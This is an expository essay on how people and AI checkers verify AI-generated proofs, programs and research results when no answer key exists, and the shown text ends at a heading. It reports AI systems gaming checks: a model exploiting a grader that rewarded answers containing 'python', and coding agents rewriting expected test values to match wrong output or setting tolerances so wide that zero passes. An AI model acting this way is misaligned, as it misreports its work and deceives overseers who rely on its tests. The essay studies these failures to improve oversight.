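# Human verification of AI output where no answer is yet known

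## What checking means when there is no answer key

Verifying AI output means deciding whether something an AI system has produced is right. The output may be a number, a program, a summary of a patient's notes, a proof or a plan for an experiment. For a long time most of this work was routine, because the people who set a model its task already knew the answer, and a computer could compare the model's answer with theirs. Language models now also produce results that nobody had before. In October 2026 OpenAI put 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts into one public repository. According to Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, about 42% of the main results came with a version written for software to check. People have to check the rest by reading them. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs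 human researchers*, argue that re-checking results now limits AI-assisted research more than generating them does, because a model's answers sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

Ground truth is the standard for judging an output right or wrong, such as the correct sum on an arithmetic test or the biopsy result that later settles a diagnosis. The overseer, or reviewer, is the person who decides whether to accept an output. An overseer can err by approving wrong work (false acceptance) or turning down correct work (false rejection). *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the usual judge in AI oversight research as weaker than the model but more trustworthy, so the judge cannot simply redo the work and compare.

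A model can also try to judge its own output without outside evidence, which is called self-verification. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that this measures the model's internal state, not whether the output is true. The difficulty is greatest in novel territory, where no answer key, published result or settled expert view exists.

### Known, testable, or a matter of judgement

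When an exam question asks for one half as a decimal and the key has 0.5, checking means comparing the answer with the key. Even this can go wrong. If the model writes "1/2", a program that compares strings of characters will mark it as an error. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of automatic checkers. One audit among them found that four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the key. Keys contain mistakes too, and wrong reference solutions affect 11% of HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. But a patient person can find and repair these faults, because the right answer can be looked up or worked out.

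Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a very long list faster than any existing one. No one has written it yet, but anyone can test a candidate by running it on many lists, timing it, and confirming that the items come out in order with none missing. Medvedev and colleagues credit tests of this kind with much of the progress in AI-written software, since they give a coding agent a clear criterion for when the job is done. Solutions to some open mathematical problems can be checked in a similar way. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents 113 problems whose solutions are unknown, each with a script that can check a proposed solution.

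In practice, test suites are incomplete, so relying on one means trusting whoever wrote the tests rather than the program. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the HumanEval tests 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, so a good share of the programs that had counted as right were wrong. In a study of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of repair jobs from real software projects, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect.

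A new proof written in ordinary prose has no answer key or checking script, so a reader must follow the argument and decide whether each step holds. A research proposal is even harder to check, because its merit depends on experiments that nobody has run. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a comparison in which AI-generated research ideas lost more of their apparent quality than human ideas did once people carried them out. A reviewer who saw only the proposals would have overrated the AI-generated ones.

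Which of these situations a reviewer is in depends on the form of the output as much as on the question. On 20 November 2026, two mathematicians' proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, became public. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own machines, and that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day. Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page prose draft that he had written by hand over twelve years. *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the draft came out before a planned year of editing and review. Readers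 using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The ground truth was the same in both cases, but nobody needed to understand Alpöge's proof to certify it, whereas a year was a reasonable allowance for editing and reviewing Masullo's prose.

### What novelty takes away

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a way to see how novelty and testability interact. Liang treats a task as a series of small decisions and defines its novelty as the fraction of them that the model's prior knowledge does not cover, so that the model cannot reliably predict what the person wants. A separate scale, from 0 to 1, gives the degree to which a machine can check the result. In Liang's illustrative formula, human effort per decision is

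ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02,

where ν is novelty, v is verifiability, and one unit is the cost of specifying one decision. With novelty at 0.8, effort comes to 0.18 when a machine can check everything, as with a new algorithm and a good test suite. It comes to 0.87 when a machine can check nothing, which is roughly the position of frontier research. These numbers are assumptions and nobody measured them, but they show why novelty alone need not be a problem. Trouble comes when work is new and also untestable.

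When reviewers check familiar work, they rely on the literature, often without noticing. If a calculation disagrees with a published value, one of the two is wrong, and the reviewer has something definite to investigate. A new result has no published value to compare it with, so if it is surprising, it could be a mistake or a discovery.

Qualified readers are also scarce and busy. In 2026 Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a long paper claiming to settle a well-known problem about magic squares. The reviewer did not look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always hide a subtle mistake and that few number theorists would agree to search a long paper for it. The proof did have a gap, which Fukui found only by formalising the argument in Lean. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes the same shortage at the public database of problems posed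 by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The database holds dozens of AI-generated proof submissions, and for a substantial number of them no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for the argument. In several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to do so themselves.

The model also has less to draw on, because it learned from what people had already written, and little has been written about a new question. Asking it the same question many times does not make up for this. Liu and colleagues point out that if training has consistently instilled an error, every sample will repeat it.

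The remaining hope is that a mistake's consequences will expose it. A program with a bug, for example, may crash on its first day of use. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues credit much of the progress of science to this kind of correction. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an aether that carried light, until experiments and a new theory led them to give it up. Such correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test and less well in fields such as psychology. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is assessing whether an advanced AI system is safe, where the consequence that exposes a mistake could be a catastrophe.

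### Judgement as a label and judgement as a gate

A person's verdict on an AI output can be used as a training label, a score from which a model learns what to produce. It can also be used as a gate, to decide whether a result goes into a journal, a product or a patient's treatment.

In training, the model produces several answers, a grader scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. Where there is no key, the scores come from people or from programs built to stand in for them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats a human label as a noisy measurement of a hidden truth, much like a reading from an imperfect thermometer. Gupta and Joshi set out what noise does to the signal. Call the rate of false acceptance ρ⁺ and the rate of false rejection ρ⁻. A right answer then earns a reward with probability 1 − ρ⁻, and a wrong one with probability ρ⁺. The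 model learns from the difference between them:

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

In one survey, an AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Its J, the share of right answers it accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted, was about 0.50, which gives half the signal of a perfect grader. A model trained on a judge's grades learns nothing if J is zero and learns to give wrong answers if J is negative.

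The pattern of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and the model still reached 72.0% accuracy, against 75.9% with clean rewards. (Another model collapsed at 30%, so this tolerance isn't reliable.) In a different experiment, the grader consistently made one mistake, which was to reward wrong answers if they contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its true success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean training. The graders in these experiments were programs, but the same mechanism could also occur with human graders. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a model trained to win people's approval will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to catch. If they are right, flawed labels teach the model errors that are also the most likely to get past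 human review later.

Quanta Magazine's *Will Computers Redefine the Roots of Math?* (2015) raises the worry that proofs rest on other proofs, so everything that depends on a flawed one shares the flaw. *Univalent Foundations* (2014), by the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky, describes an example from his own work. From 1993 onwards, several groups studied one of his papers in seminars and used it without noticing that a key lemma was false. Voevodsky discovered the error only in 1999 or 2000, while lecturing to a colleague, Pierre Deligne, who took notes and checked every step. Fortunately, a weaker lemma was enough for all the applications. In Voevodsky's view, people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when it comes from a trusted author, is hard to verify and resembles arguments known to be correct. A fluent AI proof is already hard to verify and resembles correct arguments,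 and people may come to trust its source as models build a record.

False rejection is harder to notice than false acceptance, because nothing fails when correct work goes unused. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that the main theorem of an earlier paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov could not be true. Simpson was right, but he could not identify the faulty step, and Voevodsky did not accept that the theorem was false until 2013. Other researchers came to doubt the theorem and stopped using it, but no one pursued the question.

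### Four things a reviewer may have to certify

So far "right" has meant correct, as when a conclusion follows from its premises or a program does what its specification requires. Reviewers often have to vouch for more than this, and an output can meet one standard while failing another.

The output must also answer the question that was asked. Eigner and colleagues separate the claim a researcher makes, the artefact a tool checks (such as a formal theorem or a statistical script) and the verdict the tool returns. A good tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact but doesn't check whether the artefact matches the claim. If someone changes "odd" to "prime" in a formal theorem, the software may still accept it, even though the theorem is now about something else. Sometimes the question itself is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an AI solution to a problem whose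 posted wording was vague and intended meaning uncertain. People had to decide what Erdős had meant before they could tell whether a valid proof of one reading solved the problem.

Novelty is hard to establish because it requires that the result not already exist in the literature. AI systems produced proofs of several Erdős problems in January 2026, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that one of them, number 397, had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the Mathematical Olympiad. Such cases are common. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report finding published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the database had not marked as solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an AI screening of 700 problems listed as open. It addressed 13, of which 8 already had solutions in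 the literature and 5 seemed to be new, though a search of this kind can hardly confirm that they are.

Checking also involves judging whether a result is important. Problem 728 was open, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* classes it among the minor problems solved with known methods. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the organisers tried to settle importance in advance by choosing 68 open problems for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, with formally verified solutions. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, their effect on mathematics still depends on whether experts come to understand the solutions and the ideas in them. Tao says more generally that a verified proof still has to be explained, accepted by other mathematicians and worked into the standard theory of its field, and that these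 stages are slow.

Researchers who release AI results in bulk have begun to make some of these distinctions explicit. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which reports AI-generated arguments in a branch of analysis, does not guarantee that they are correct, that they answer the source question as intended, or that they are new. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) separates checking whether a result is correct from checking whether it contributes anything. These four judgements require different knowledge. Software may settle correctness once someone has stated the claim precisely, but the person who asked the question has to say what they meant, judging novelty takes someone who knows the literature, and judging importance may take a whole field. Anyone who wants to rely on a new AI result therefore has to ask who can make each judgement and how reliably.

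## What models can and cannot check about their own work

If models could reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones, people would need to do much less checking for correctness. The best-known evidence that they can't dates from 2023. Models have changed a great deal since then, and some are now trained specifically on checking, so that evidence may no longer hold.

### Asking the model to look again

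The simplest method is to show a model its own answer and ask it to find problems. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tried this by prompting models for an answer, then for a critique of that answer, and then for a new answer based on the critique. After two rounds, GPT-4's score on school arithmetic problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. On the arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but when it made a change, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

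Earlier researchers had reported gains from much the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the use of an answer key. The earlier researchers had stopped the revisions as soon as the answer was right, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. When no answer is yet known, there is no key for deciding when to stop.

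*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that self-correction works when the prompt doesn't hint that the answer is wrong and the model runs at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next word. I doubt these conditions made the method work for the models of that period, because Huang and colleagues had already tried them together.

Huang and colleagues used a neutral prompt and temperature zero. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 91.5% to 90.0%, a difference of three questions in 200, and Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

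Since then, mainly the training has changed. Newer reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they often stop to check it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that when mistakes were inserted into models' working, the models could recover within a single answer, including some without special training in reasoning. The flat claim that models cannot correct themselves is therefore out of date. It is less clear how much the visible checking achieves. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models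 Better Reasoners*, cite analyses in which most of it had little effect on the final answer.

For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that, by its own estimate, it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed problems that already had solutions or whose wording was faulty, which left 87. The model's stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, but it solved nine problems, or 10.3%.

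The model's probabilities still ranked the problems usefully. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use such numbers to decide which problems to try first, but not which results to believe. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, which is a different task from judging a finished proof. But it repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof, an error that matters for both tasks. One conjecture that it rated at 90% came down to a set of inequalities that it could not establish. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports similar optimism in AI-written papers, and describes a round of editing in which the two researchers toned down the claims.

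### Comparing many attempts

Another method, self-consistency, puts the same question to a model several times and takes the most common answer, with no critique needed. It works when right answers agree and wrong ones vary. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% on the arithmetic problems with one response, 82.5% with a vote among three and 88.2% with a vote among nine. They also tested a debate, in which copies of the model read and criticised one another's answers. The debate, also using nine responses, scored 83.0%, lower than the nine-response vote.

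Voting fails when the wrong answers agree. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions about medical images, then answer them again without seeing their first answers. When the first answer was wrong, the second was the same or compatible with it in 79.0% of cases.

Proofs are also hard to vote on, since two correct proofs of a theorem may have no step in common, but one can vote on verdicts about a proof. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a specially trained checker read each proof eight times, and accepted the proof only if the checker judged it valid every time. This raised the share of invalid proofs that the checker rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, and lowered the share of valid proofs that it accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. That is worthwhile wherever accepting an invalid proof would do serious harm. If each reading had missed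 23% of invalid proofs independently of the others, only about one invalid proof in 130,000 would have passed all eight, but 15% did. The errors are correlated, meaning that the readings tend to go wrong on the same proofs, so each extra reading adds little.

### A second model as the checker

If a model shares its own blind spots, a different model ought to do better. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 models on nine sets of questions with known answers, among them Sudoku puzzles, logic problems, school mathematics and graduate-level science. They compared models judging their own solutions, those of other models in the same family (such as a larger and a smaller Llama 3), and those of other families. Their measure of usefulness is

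gain = precision − solver accuracy,

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right ones and 24 wrong ones. Precision is then 69% and the gain is 9 points. A checker that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families, and they shrank as the solver's and checker's answers became more alike. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers of their own or from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that part of this result may arise because strong models already check their work while solving,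 which leaves fewer errors for a separate check to catch. They used openly available models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the size of the gains may well differ for the much larger models of late 2026.

The medical-image study by Jin and colleagues measured this self-preference more directly, using six small open-weight models and five sets of questions. When shown their own wrong answers in a fresh session, the models accepted 71.0% of them on average. Leniency alone could explain that figure, so each model also judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The researchers then adjusted for lenient checkers and for models whose mistakes were easy to miss. All six models still favoured their own errors. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the checker had produced it. A checker that accepts half of other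 models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% of its own at the low end of that range and about 90% at the high end.

Such verdicts do harm when a model uses them as feedback. Jin and colleagues let models use their own checks to revise their answers over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 66.9–96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had been approved by the models, which corrected only 1.5–5.9%.

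The researchers designed a better way to ask the model to check an answer. The model first produces a rival answer and works out which visible detail would decide between the two. A fresh session then looks for that detail without knowing either answer, and what it finds decides the verdict. False acceptance was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best competing method that also kept the original answer hidden. The same model did every step, so part of the weakness lay in the procedure. Medical images are also a hard case, since false acceptance was 22–34 points lower on general images in a side comparison.

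In mathematics, Kong and colleagues tested much stronger models on 888 AI-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral exam problems. Experts with doctoral-level training had already marked the proofs. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. When a rejection counted only if its reasons agreed with the experts', GPT-5.5's rejection rate for invalid proofs fell to 55.1%, so it had rejected a fair number of them for the wrong reasons. The test is harder than everyday use because the researchers had removed proofs that were easy to judge.

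On problems that appeared in both halves of the benchmark, models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting bad ones (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they were hardly better at checking proofs overall (0.21). GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them over harmless issues such as a conventional omission.

The checking procedure matters here too. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checker that examines a proof step by step, audits the outside theorems the proof relies on, and confirms any suspected flaw before reporting it. It caught all ten invalid research-level proofs in the test and passed eight of the eleven valid ones. GPT-5.4 with plain prompting repeatedly accepted invalid proofs. The result is encouraging, but 21 proofs are too few to establish a reliable error rate.

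### Training a model to check

So far nearly all of these checkers have been general-purpose models. The best evidence that self-verification can work comes from models trained for it. Chen and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models only to judge their own solutions to mathematics problems. A program labelled each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with a reference answer. This training raised the smallest model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions from 45.6% to 62.3%, while ordinary training in solving problems left it at 46.0%.

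The models also became better at solving problems, although nobody had rewarded them for it. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the smallest model averaged 21.7%, compared with 20.2% after ordinary training. The largest scored about the same as it did after ordinary training (38.4% against 38.9%) while writing about a quarter as much text. When the researchers alternated the two kinds of training, the largest model scored 40.3%. So models can learn to check, but practice at solving problems does not reliably teach them to do it.

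Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, extended the idea to proofs, which may have no final answer to compare. Before this training, their proof-writing model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. Experts scored a sample of AI-written proofs for problems from olympiads and similar contests, giving 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fatally flawed. The researchers then trained a verifier to predict the scores.

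This left a loophole, because the verifier could earn full marks for the right score while inventing the flaws. Experts therefore graded its critiques as well, and another model, the meta-verifier, learned from those grades to judge whether the reported flaws were real. Finally the proof-writer learned to produce a proof together with an assessment of it. Leaving aside a condition on format, its reward was

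R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

The second term depends on the self-assessment matching the verifier's score. A model that writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect gets no reward, while one that rates the same proof worthless and correctly explains why gets up to 0.24.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones. The verifier evaluated each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every flaw it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the flaws, the proof was labelled correct. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

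The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the proofs. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and when a proof fell short, the model could usually identify the real faults. On these problems, then, the model could largely identify which of its proofs were right, which is evidence against any blanket claim that models can't verify their own work.

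The skill may not carry over to different kinds of problems. The labels came from problems that people had already solved, or from experts who could mark the proofs. Chen and colleagues discarded every question the model got wrong in all its attempts, because such questions were beyond its ability and taught it little. Open problems are quite likely to be of that kind. The researchers worked only on mathematics, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, and leave other fields as an open question.

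There is evidence that training transfers to proofs closer to the training data. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers on competition proofs, keeping only those on which five verdicts from three models agreed. In the batches the researchers kept, human auditors agreed with 94.3% of the labels they sampled. The smallest verifier improved by 5.2 points on the team's own test, and by 4.9 and 8.2 points on two collections made by other researchers.

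Kong and colleagues trained a checker on about 2,000 expert annotations. It scored 82.1 on a measure that balances accepting valid proofs with rejecting invalid ones, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The test proofs were new to the checker but came from the same exam-style benchmark, so trained verification seems to work on new problems of a familiar kind. There is much less evidence that it works on research problems. Labelling proofs by agreement among models is also riskier in research, because a proof with a flaw that all the models miss enters the training data labelled as correct.

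### Tests that agents write for themselves

Software should be the best case for self-checking, because a coding agent can run its program and see what happens. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) found that the share of correct programs from one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rose from 32.9% to 65.9% once it could run and revise its code. But the agent still decides what to test and what result to expect.

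In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote tests from a specification alone. Depending on the model, the tests passed a correct, human-written program in only 30–56% of cases and failed 13–84% of wrong programs. Claude Fable 5's tests passed the correct program 55.9% of the time and passed 87% of the wrong ones. If these figures are accurate, passing Fable 5's tests was evidence that a program was wrong, because wrong programs passed more often than correct ones. However, the 87% figure is very uncertain because the wrong programs came from only seven software projects.

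Other measurements are more favorable to agents. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) uses mutation scores, the share of small faults planted in a program that the tests detect. Claude's tests caught 75.2%, human tests 56.6% and those of OpenAI's Codex 54.6%. These results don't contradict the poor ones, because mutation testing treats an existing program as correct and measures whether the tests notice a change. An agent that has just written a new program needs tests based on what the program should do, and if it has misunderstood that, its tests will be wrong too.

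The number of tests an agent writes is little indication of whether it solved the task. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reviews an experiment in which agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved, and telling them to write more or fewer made no significant difference. A project's existing tests can't be relied on to check the agent's work either. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that, in real contributions by agents, existing tests ran only 61.5% of the lines agents had changed in Java and 27.0% in Python.

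Hamdi and colleagues studied how self-testing goes wrong by examining 249 runs in which an agent submitted a program that then failed an independent evaluation. The 17 tasks came from finite element analysis, which engineers use to compute how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. Most of the runs showed more than one weakness.

| Weakness in the agent's checking | Share of the 249 runs | Example |
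|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few situations | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Checks were too general to establish the numbers | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 treated symmetry and similar properties as confirmation that its method was correct |
| Tests and program shared an error or an unchecked assumption | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material property in both the program and the expected results |
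| The agent adjusted the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the output | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong answer |
| The agent changed the program after its last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edited a formula and submitted the new version untested |
| The test allowed too large an error | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna set a tolerance so wide that an answer of zero would have passed |

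AI judges assigned the categories, and another model settled the 145 runs on which they disagreed, so the shares are approximate. The shares also don't show how often self-testing caught a mistake in time, because the researchers looked only at failures.

The most common weaknesses look fixable by more thorough testing, but a shared misreading needs another person or model to read the specification. Hamdi and colleagues therefore tried separate agents for writing and testing. GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs, and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them without seeing the source code. The estimated chance that three attempts in a row would succeed was 88.8%, compared with 78.8% for the best agent working alone. Some of that difference may come from the models rather than the division of labour, since the study did not run either model alone. Six of the 85 programs that the tester approved were still wrong.

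### Real errors in published papers

Exam proofs and programming tasks are easy to mark, but the errors that matter most in research are those that expert authors and referees missed. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers containing 91 errors that led to a correction or retraction. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Over eight runs, models rarely found the same error more than once.

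Newer scores are much higher. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on the 29 SPOT errors that involved equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them. The team's own tool, which divides a paper into parts, uses more computation on the difficult ones and combines the results, found 26. These scores can't be compared directly with the 21.1%, because the newer test leaves out other kinds of error, such as duplicated figures, and its grading more readily accepts correct descriptions in different words. Even so, models have clearly improved at finding errors in equations and proofs.

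The figures cover errors found but not false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that reports ten issues per reading, with a 10% chance that the critical one is among them. Ten readings would leave a person about 100 issues to check for one real find. Their tool is meant to avoid this by merging duplicates and searching the web to check that cited results exist. When they offered it to authors submitting to a leading conference in theoretical computer science, 55.8% of those who answered a survey said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

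Scores fall again on harder material. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests models on mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error. Even with the results of eight readings pooled, the models missed about 40% of the known errors, and they flagged several other passages per paper. Some of those passages may contain unrecorded mistakes, but a mathematician would have to read them to find out.

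Researchers can also plant errors, which gives them a complete answer key. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) mentions a group at the University of Chicago whose best set-up found 71.6% of planted errors, and warns that planted errors may not resemble natural ones.

The model's task also seems to matter. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment with 133 accepted papers in AI and language processing. Edits that damaged a paper's scientific soundness did not change automated reviewers' scores by a statistically significantly larger amount than cosmetic edits did. A model that can find an error when asked to look for one may still miss it when writing a general review.

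### Which errors self-checking catches and which it leaves

Models are now good at catching local mistakes in their own work, such as a slip in a calculation or a program that crashes. When authors tried Google's tool, it found missing absolute-value signs, inequalities pointing the wrong way and off-by-one counts. A model can find such mistakes by rereading a line or running it, without changing its interpretation of the problem.

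Models more often miss gaps in a long argument. Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted in the tests by Kong and colleagues, 74 contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, and 25 were incomplete or referred wrongly to earlier steps. Only two of the 94 failures in GPT-5.5's own proofs were of this second kind, so a model that rarely makes an error may still miss it in someone else's work.

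If a model's work and its check rest on the same false assumption, repeating the check will probably not reveal the error, however many times the model does it. Examples include Kimi K3's misread material property and the medical models that misread the same image twice. Something from outside the original line of thought can expose such an error, such as a model from another family or a measurement that shows which of two answers is right.

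Models are worst at checking whether their work answers the right question. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model listed five problems as open that already had published solutions. It also correctly answered two other conjectures as they were worded, but the wording left out a condition. In one of them, setting a certain quantity to zero made the equation trivial. Another copy of the model approved the answers, and Lean accepted the formal proofs. The researchers excluded both results because neither solved the problem its author had meant to pose.

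## When checking is easier than producing, and when it is not

A human overseer is worth having only if judging a piece of work takes much less effort than doing it. For some tasks the difference is enormous. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but anyone given the right pair can confirm it in a split second by multiplying.

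Factoring 8,051 is a small example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Someone who tries dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, will fail 22 times before 83 works, but checking the answer "83 times 97" takes one multiplication. Each extra digit in the number makes this kind of search about three times as long, while the multiplication gets only a little slower.

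The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate, a piece of extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer without repeating the search. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that is short and quick to check, meaning that its length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. "Does this number have a factor below 90?" and "Can this Sudoku be completed?" are both such questions. The Sudoku is similar to the examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, since filling in the grid takes many attempts but checking a full one is trivial. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some questions in this class cannot be solved quickly, even though their solutions can be checked quickly.

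The definition does not guarantee an easy check for "no" answers, or for claims that something holds in every case. Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. It holds for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. That one case refutes the claim, and a schoolchild can check it, but the forty successes before it did not prove the claim. If the claim had been true, establishing it would have required a proof. A reader would have had to check every step of that proof to confirm it, though finding one wrong step would have been enough to reject it.

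How hard an answer is to check also depends on whether the producer supplies evidence with it. A commenter on alignment researcher John Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* reverses the factoring example. Producing a number with exactly two prime factors is easy, because one only has to multiply two primes, but someone given only the number must factor it to confirm that it has this property. If the producer also hands over the primes, checking is easy again. An overseer can therefore save a great deal of work by asking for answers that come with their own evidence, where such evidence exists.

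### Reading a long new argument

Suppose a model returns a 50-page proof of something nobody has proved before. If the proof is written in a formal language, it is a complete certificate that software can check. A prose proof is an incomplete certificate, and the reader has to fill in the missing steps.

The reader first writes down exactly what the proof claims, with every condition, and compares it with the original question. This takes minutes if the terms are standard. It can take days if the proof introduces its own definitions, because the reader has to learn them before judging whether they are the right ones. A vague question, such as Erdős problem 728, adds to the work.

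Most of a long proof is routine, so an experienced reader looks for the decisive step, where the argument does something that earlier attempts could not. Human authors often explain more at that step. A model may not, so the reader may have to work through most of the argument to find it.

After finding the decisive step in a proof, a careful reader puts the text aside and tries to derive that step independently. This is the best protection against persuasive wording, but it requires the reader to produce part of the proof again. If the proof has one hard lemma, the reader need only redo that lemma, but when the difficulty is spread over forty, checking takes nearly as much work and much the same skill as writing the proof.

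Testing special cases takes less work. The reader sets a variable to zero, or takes the smallest example, and sees whether the theorem still holds. A single failure shows that the theorem is false, but it may not show where the proof went wrong. Without a faulty step to point to, the reader may fail to convince the author, as Simpson failed to convince Voevodsky. In some fields, even the smallest interesting case is too big to work out by hand.

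Two checks require sources outside the text. The reader has to open each citation and confirm that the work exists, that it proves what the argument needs, and that its conditions hold here. Confirming that the work exists takes a minute, but confirming that its conditions hold may mean reading another 50-page paper. The reader also has to search for earlier work that already contains the result. A search may find such work quickly, but it can never establish that none exists, because that would require checking all earlier work, including any that uses different vocabulary.

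### What researchers do in practice

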